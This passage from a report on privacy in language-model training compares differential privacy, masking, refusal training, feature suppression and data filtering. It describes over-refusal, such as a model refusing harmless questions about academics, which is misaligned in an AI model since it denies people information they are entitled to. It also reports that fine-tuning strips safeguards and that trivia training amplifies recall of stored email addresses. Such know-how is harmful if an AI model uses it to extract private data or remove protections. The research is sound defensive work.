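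More examples would help a model separate the relevant details from the rest. Brown and colleagues show that in some of their tasks, a far smaller model can still be accurate if it has enough data. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) similarly finds that memorization is necessary in settings where the learner has just one relevant example. Collecting more accounts of the drug reaction could therefore reduce how much a model has to retain about each patient, but it would put more patients in the training data.

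### The price of a guarantee

Differential privacy avoids the problem of sorting details by limiting the influence of every training record. A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *O* of possible results,

Pr(*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*) ≤ e^ε × Pr(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *O*) + δ

If ε and δ were both zero, the record could not affect the model. With ε = 2, including the record can make any result at most e² (about 7.4) times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ.

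The usual way to achieve this changes each training step:

1. **Clipping:** The software works out separately how each record would change the model's parameters, and scales down any change above a fixed size. An unusual record then can't have an outsized effect.
2. **Noise:** The software adds random noise to the combined change before applying it. The noise hides the contribution of any one record, while patterns that many records share remain visible.

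Differentially private training treats a useful fact found on only one page the same way as a secret found on only one page, so accuracy drops most on rare information. Feldman cites image experiments in which a differentially private model identified house numbers with 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the same model trained normally. Such models mostly fail on unusual examples, and their accuracy falls further for groups with little training data.

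*VaultGemma* describes a 1-billion-parameter model that Google pretrained entirely with differential privacy, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Larger batches reduce the effect of the noise, so Google combined about 518,000 sequences in each update. Google's test found no memorization, but the table shows a large loss of capability.

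| Benchmark | What it tests | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA | Social situations | 46.2% | 49.3% | – |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA | Recalling facts | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google's researchers judged VaultGemma about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. The relative drop in performance is largest on TriviaQA, as the long-tail theory predicts. Privacy may not account for the whole drop, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 training recipe.

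Ramesh and colleagues made a closer comparison, between VaultGemma and Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mix of data but has twice as many parameters. They had each model write encyclopedia articles and used another language model to check the claims against Wikipedia. On science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.3% of Gemma 2's. GPT-2 XL reached 39.1%, although it is older than the Wikipedia articles. On AI topics, VaultGemma clearly outscored GPT-2 XL, 43.2% to 27.7%.

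Where VaultGemma had failed to learn something, it made false claims instead of leaving it out. This indirectly supports the worry that a model with fewer facts about Hanne would invent some, though the articles were mostly about science and technology, not private people.

Ramesh and colleagues also tested how often a fact must appear before a model learns it. They trained GPT-2 with 15 passes over a set of invented facts. Without differential privacy, it learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. These thresholds don't carry over to large-scale pretraining, since the experiment used only 30 facts and VaultGemma can answer some trivia questions with ε at 2. But the experiment illustrates how differential privacy can keep a model from learning harmless facts along with private ones.

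### Protecting a sequence doesn't protect a person

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence at a time, but Hanne's phone number may appear in many. If it appears in *k* sequences, the general bound on their combined effect rises from e^ε to e^(*k*ε), and the allowance δ grows too. With ε = 2, the factor is about 400 for three sequences and 22,000 for five. At 13 sequences, the allowance exceeds 1. Since no probability can be higher than 1, the guarantee then puts no limit on the chance that the model reveals the number, though the model may still not reveal it.

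A single web page can count as several sequences because the guarantee treats each copy of a document as a separate record. Google's training mix included some documents up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. Removing the duplicates would therefore make the guarantee more meaningful for the people on those pages.

Lukas and colleagues explain that the problem arises because the person who supplied a record may not be the person it describes. If ten club members each write an email about Hanne's illness, differential privacy can hide whether any one of them contributed an email, but not the illness, which all ten emails mention.

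The experiment on court cases compared differential privacy at ε = 8 with masking. The last row gives the score on a membership test, where guessing would score 50%.

| Measure | No defence | Differential privacy | Masking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Personal details extracted | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct name chosen from 100 | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Membership test | 96% | 50% | 82% | 50% |

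With differential privacy alone, the model still revealed some personal details, but never one that appeared only once in the training data. Masking stopped the leaks that the researchers' software could detect, but it was still fairly easy to tell which documents the model had trained on. Using both methods fixed that problem without raising perplexity any further, so a hospital that already masks its records might be able to add differential privacy with little further loss of capability.

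A developer could instead treat everything that mentions Hanne as one record. That would protect her as a person, but the developer would first have to find every mention. Lukas and colleagues point out that the number of records to group together is often unknown, and that assuming the worst case badly damages the model.

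## Can refusal training do the job instead?

A developer has to find Hanne Dekker's phone number in the corpus before masking it. Refusal training doesn't require that search, because the developer trains the model to decline requests for private phone numbers in general. That training should cover Hanne's number even if nobody at the company has seen it.

### How a model learns to decline

Developers teach refusals in post-training, usually in three steps:

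1. **Examples:** Staff write requests, such as "What is Hanne Dekker's home number?", together with good answers. They then fine-tune the model to answer in the same way.
2. **Scoring:** The model writes several answers to each of many new requests. Human reviewers score them, or another model does so using written principles.
3. **Reinforcement:** Training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable.

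Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a mix of these methods in its notice on model training. OpenAI also post-trains its models not to repeat training data, which could help when a model starts to recite the club's page without being asked about Hanne.

These steps score what a model writes, not what it has stored. "I can't share that" earns the same score whether or not the parameters encode Hanne's number. A simple formula separates the two:

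chance of disclosure = chance that the model answers × chance that its answer is right

Refusal training lowers the chance that the model answers, and data minimization lowers the chance that its answer is right. Suppose a model answers 2% of requests for Hanne's number, and half of those answers are right. Each request then has a 1% chance of success, and someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting the number at least once, if the attempts are independent. If minimization also cuts the share of right answers from 50% to 1%, the chance over 100 requests falls to about 2%.

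### What OpenAI and Anthropic train for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, prohibits them from giving out people's private or sensitive details when asked, even if those details already appear on a web page. What counts as private depends on context. For example, a model should give out a public official's office number but not their personal number. Neither users nor businesses that build products on the model can switch this rule off.

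In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who wants to propose a partnership to a company asks for every employee's email address, home address, phone number and credit card details. The model should withhold the private details and suggest another way to make contact. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model guesses addresses such as first.last@acme.com and sends test emails to see which bounce. Data minimization couldn't prevent such guesses.

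The rule has an exception for text that users supply. If someone uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers, the model should make it. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the details, so rearranging them adds little risk. The model must not fill in details that are missing from the file.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists privacy, along with the right to access information, among many values that Claude should weigh when they conflict. Disclosing private information isn't on its short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude should consider how severe the harm would be, how many people it would affect, and whether the information is freely available anyway. It should never assume that an unhelpful answer is the safe choice.

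In an older, stricter version of its training notice, Anthropic wrote that it trained Claude not to disclose personal data from the training text "even if prompted", and to prefer the response with the least private information about others. The current wording leaves more to judgment, but that doesn't show how much the models' behaviour changed.

The two companies' rules would probably lead to the same answer when someone asks how to join Hanne's club, since the club publishes her number for that purpose. The answers could differ if someone asks for her personal number without giving a reason. The fact that the number is already online counts in favour of answering under Anthropic's rules, but isn't enough under OpenAI's.

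### What refusals can do that filters can't

A filter has to treat Hanne's number the same way for every future user. If it masks the number, people who want to join the club can't get it from the model's memory, but if it leaves the number in, a stalker may be able to get it too. A model trained to refuse can treat these requests differently, at least when the wording reveals the purpose.

Refusals can also prevent disclosures that don't depend on the training data. A model can decline to guess a forum user's location from their posts, or to search the web for someone's home address. But it has to recognize that it is about to reveal something private. When Huang and colleagues' assistants booked hotel rooms with a fridge for medical supplies, nobody had asked about the user's health, so there was no obvious request to refuse.

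Developers can change refusals much faster than training data. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced new rules for teenage users less than two months after the October version of the Model Spec. Putting a new rule into practice may take more post-training, but the developer doesn't have to repeat pretraining. If a company decides that judges' home addresses need more protection, it can train its existing model to withhold them, while a better data filter would help only the next model trained from scratch.

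Mistakes are also easier to reverse with refusal training than with filtering. A developer whose model refuses too many questions about minor novelists can relax the refusal rule. If a filter had removed the novelists' biographies from the corpus, the developer would have to train the model on the missing text.

### Refusing the wrong things

A model can easily learn to treat any question about a named person as a privacy problem. OpenAI's examples of this mistake are refusing to provide the contact details of a mayor's office or to list estate agents who specialize in homes in a particular town. Estate agents are private individuals, but they want customers to find them.

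Models from different developers vary widely in how readily they refuse questions about people. In the *Profiling for Pennies* audit, Qwen3 Coder refused far more questions about academics than GPT-4o did. Without web search, it refused nearly all of them. Academics have public professional lives, so it was probably withholding a lot of harmless information.

Shared names create another problem, because applying a rule about public figures requires identifying which person the user means. Suppose a second Hanne Dekker is the mayor of a large city. A user who asks for the mayor's number might get a refusal because the model associates the name with a private person. Worse, the model might classify Hanne Dekker as a public figure and give out the beekeeper's number.

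OpenAI's privacy examples don't cover this case, and there seem to be no published figures on how often it happens. OpenAI wants models to cite sources for personal data where possible, which would let the user see that the number comes from a beekeeping club. This works best when the model has just found the page through search, because it often can't identify the source of a number it learned in training.

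Outsiders also can't check how well the refusals work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on an August update to ChatGPT, gives scores for eight kinds of disallowed content, including hate, gore and self-harm, but none for personal details. The scores measure how often a model avoids producing disallowed content, so a model that refused every request would get full marks. A score for personal details calculated the same way wouldn't show whether the model refuses requests it should answer.

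### Trivia training that brings out email addresses

Later training can make stored details easier to reach without changing how often a model refuses. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Renfei Zhang and Niloofar Mireshghallah tested this on three instruction-following models that often declined to give out addresses or failed to recall them.

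The researchers chose 200 people from the Enron emails. They left out anyone whose address followed an obvious pattern, such as first.last, because a model could guess it. They gave each model the names and asked for the addresses, using five wordings and allowing ten attempts per question. In a separate test, they asked the models to list any Enron addresses, without giving any names.

Next, they trained the models by reinforcement learning on 1,052 factual questions with answers from Wikipedia. The training data contained no email addresses. An answer earned 1 point if it included the right fact, 0.1 if it didn't, and nothing if it was empty. The table compares the models before and after this training.

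| Model | Addresses recalled from names | Real addresses listed without names | Requests by name refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% → 5.0% | 0 → 16 | 86.3% → 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 5.0% → 13.5% | 5 → 65 | 12.9% → 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% → 37.0% | 50 → 83 | 8.8% → 8.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model with 671 billion parameters, recalled 31 of the 200 addresses before the training and 74 after. This was the biggest absolute gain, but the smallest model's recall grew by the largest factor, from one address to ten. The models also differ in architecture and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

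Recall increased mainly because the models got better at retrieving addresses they had already stored, not because they refused less. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused exactly as often as before, yet its recall more than doubled. Qwen3-8B answered about 1.4 times as many requests but recalled ten times as many addresses. Qwen3.5 answered about 6% more requests, while its recall rose by 170%. A developer who checked only refusal rates before releasing the retrained DeepSeek model would have missed the increase in its recall.

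To check for lucky guesses, Zhang and Mireshghallah also asked for the addresses of 100 invented employees. Recall of these stayed at zero. But the invented addresses combined part of a name with a two-digit number, which may be harder to guess than a real address based on, say, a nickname. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer control. Later training raised recovery of email addresses from 42% to 63% in a model previously trained on them, but left it at 13% in a matched model that had not been.

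Greater willingness to answer may explain part of the rise in the results without names, such as Qwen3-8B's increase from no real addresses to 16. The share of DeepSeek-V3.1's listed addresses that were real stayed at about 82% after the training, which implies that its list grew from about 61 addresses to about 101. A model could also refuse this request by returning an empty list, and the refusal rates don't include this test.

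The "benign" training questions were also more like the test than that label suggests. One asks for a named person's birthday. Rewarding a model for answering such questions trains it to produce a fact about someone from their name, which the email address test also requires. Training on mathematics might have less effect. The researchers also reported results for the version of each model with the highest recall, which may exaggerate the gains. They tested only email addresses from one company.

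Even so, the study shows the weakness of relying on refusals alone. DeepSeek-V3.1 declined fewer than one in ten requests for these addresses before it was trained on trivia, so its difficulty recalling them was their main protection. That protection shrank after the training. A developer could have prevented the model from learning most of these addresses by leaving the Enron emails out of pretraining, although it might still have learned some from copies on other websites.

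### Can developers switch off the stored details?

Another option is to suppress personal details inside the trained model. Researchers look for patterns in the model's internal activity, called features, that seem to correspond to names or phone numbers, and weaken them. Developers usually call this a success if the model gives the true details a lower probability afterwards.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, found that this measure is misleading. They fine-tuned three models on invented medical notes, then tried to suppress names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses at three depths in each model, for a total of 36 cases. By the usual measure, 17 looked successful. As a comparison, the researchers made equally large changes to the models' activity in random directions, and they also checked whether the true details had moved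 down the models' rankings of likely tokens. Only one case passed all the tests.

In most of the other cases that had looked successful, the change may simply have disrupted the model. In two of the cases that failed the stricter tests, weakening names also cut scores on medical and general exams by 12 to 34 percentage points. In the one case that passed, exam scores changed by at most one point. Selective suppression is possible, but current methods rarely find the right feature. As with unlearning, developers would still have to show that the details cannot be extracted.

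### Filtering compared with safeguards added later

No one appears to have fully compared filtering with refusal training for personal details. The closest experiment concerns hazardous biology. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats.

The filter first searched each document for terms common in papers on dangerous biology. About 92% of pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. The strictest version of the filter removed all the rest. Another version used a small classifier to review the flagged documents from the last stage of pretraining and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

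For comparison, the researchers applied a safeguard called circuit breaking to a model trained on the unfiltered text. Circuit breaking changes a trained model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal activity, whereas refusal training teaches the model to decline. Developers apply both after pretraining, when the model has already been trained on the original text. Circuit breaking was among the strongest safeguards of this kind in earlier tests.

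The researchers then attacked the models in several ways. The table summarizes the results.

| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Little hazardous knowledge | Little hazardous knowledge |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles | No change | Protection soon fails |
| Fine-tuning on hazardous biology | Substantial resistance for 10,000 steps | Protection fails far sooner |
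| Prompt includes a passage with the answer | Model uses the passage | Model struggles to use it |
| Fine-tuning plus a passage with the answer | Protection fails | Protection fails |

The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as models with safeguards added later. The longest attack used about 300 million tokens of biology papers and took 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a determined amateur who had the papers could easily have run it. Filtering did not measurably reduce unrelated abilities, such as common-sense reasoning or knowledge of law and history.

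The Wikipedia result is more worrying for ordinary users, because someone who fine-tunes a protected model on harmless articles may remove its safeguards without meaning to. Filtering doesn't have this problem, because the model never learned the filtered information and the articles don't contain it.

But filtering did not stop a model from using hazardous information in its prompt, such as text from a web search. Circuit breaking helped with this, and models with both protections did best on most tests. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two.

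### Does the result carry over to personal details?

In one way, filtering should work even better for phone numbers than for biology. An attacker can teach a filtered model biology with papers on the subject, though the dataset used in these attacks and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to create. But a model trained without Hanne's number can't learn it from other people's contact details. The attacker would have to supply the number, and so wouldn't need the model. This doesn't apply to details that a model can guess, such as her work address.

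But personal details are much harder to filter. Papers on dangerous viruses share a specialized vocabulary, so a list of terms catches most of them, and a developer can accept losing some harmless papers too. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of pretraining documents. A blunt rule for personal details, such as removing every page with a name and a phone number, would discard the websites of many shops, clubs and clinics. The rule would also miss a page that describes someone's illness but gives no phone number.

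Missed documents also matter more for a privacy filter than for a biology filter. A model trained on a few missed biology papers may learn some isolated facts but still do badly across a thousand test questions. If the pages that contain Hanne's number get through a privacy filter, it doesn't help her that the model never learned anyone else's.

O'Brien and colleagues also suggest distinguishing knowledge from behaviour. Filtering seems to work against precise facts that come from a small part of the corpus, but less well against general tendencies, such as writing insults or going along with harmful requests. In experiments by other researchers, models trained on text without toxic material were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour, perhaps because they had learned less about what to avoid.

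Both kinds of problem arise in privacy. Hanne's phone number is a precise fact, so filtering suits it. Willingness to compile a profile of her from public pages is a tendency, which a model could still have after training on a perfectly filtered corpus. If the findings on toxic text carry over, heavy masking might make a model worse at recognizing private information, though the biology experiments didn't test this.

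The researchers also see a use for filtered models' remaining ability to work with information in a prompt. A company could keep hazardous knowledge out of its model and store it in a database that only trusted users can search. Hanne's club could use the same design. A model trained without her number could look it up in the membership list when a committee member asks, and the club could control who has access. A model that relied on refusal training would have to infer from the conversation whether the user was really on the committee.

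### Which measure covers which route?

The table compares the main measures by the ways someone could learn about Hanne. The last column applies if a company runs the model on its own servers and users can't change it.

| Route | Deduplication | Source exclusion and masking | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim repetition | Helps with copied pages | Stops it for details that developers find | Helps, but unusual prompts may get through |
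| Association recall | Helps little with varied mentions | Stops it for details that developers find | Helps when the model recognizes a private request |
| Attribute inference | No | Very little | Helps when the model recognizes a private request |
| Lookup through search | No | No | Helps when the model recognizes a private request |
| Details in the user's own files | No | No | Helps little, since users often need these details |

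Refusal training covers more routes than the other measures, including source exclusion and masking, but on every route it depends on the model judging correctly each time. If source exclusion or masking removes every copy of an arbitrary number from the training data, no prompt can make the model recall it.

The last column doesn't apply to open-weight models. The developer can't monitor what people ask, block Hanne's number in the output, or update copies already on other people's computers. Anyone can also train the refusals away. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred fine-tuning steps, and often fewer, have been enough to undo earlier safeguards. Leaving data out of the corpus is then the only protection that reliably survives, and it still doesn't stop someone from connecting the model to a search engine.

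A company that keeps its model on its own servers can rely more on refusals, because it can watch for attacks and correct mistakes. But it loses some of that advantage if it lets customers fine-tune the model. The company might reject training files full of email addresses, but the questions that made DeepSeek-V3.1 recall more than twice as many Enron addresses would look like a harmless quiz.
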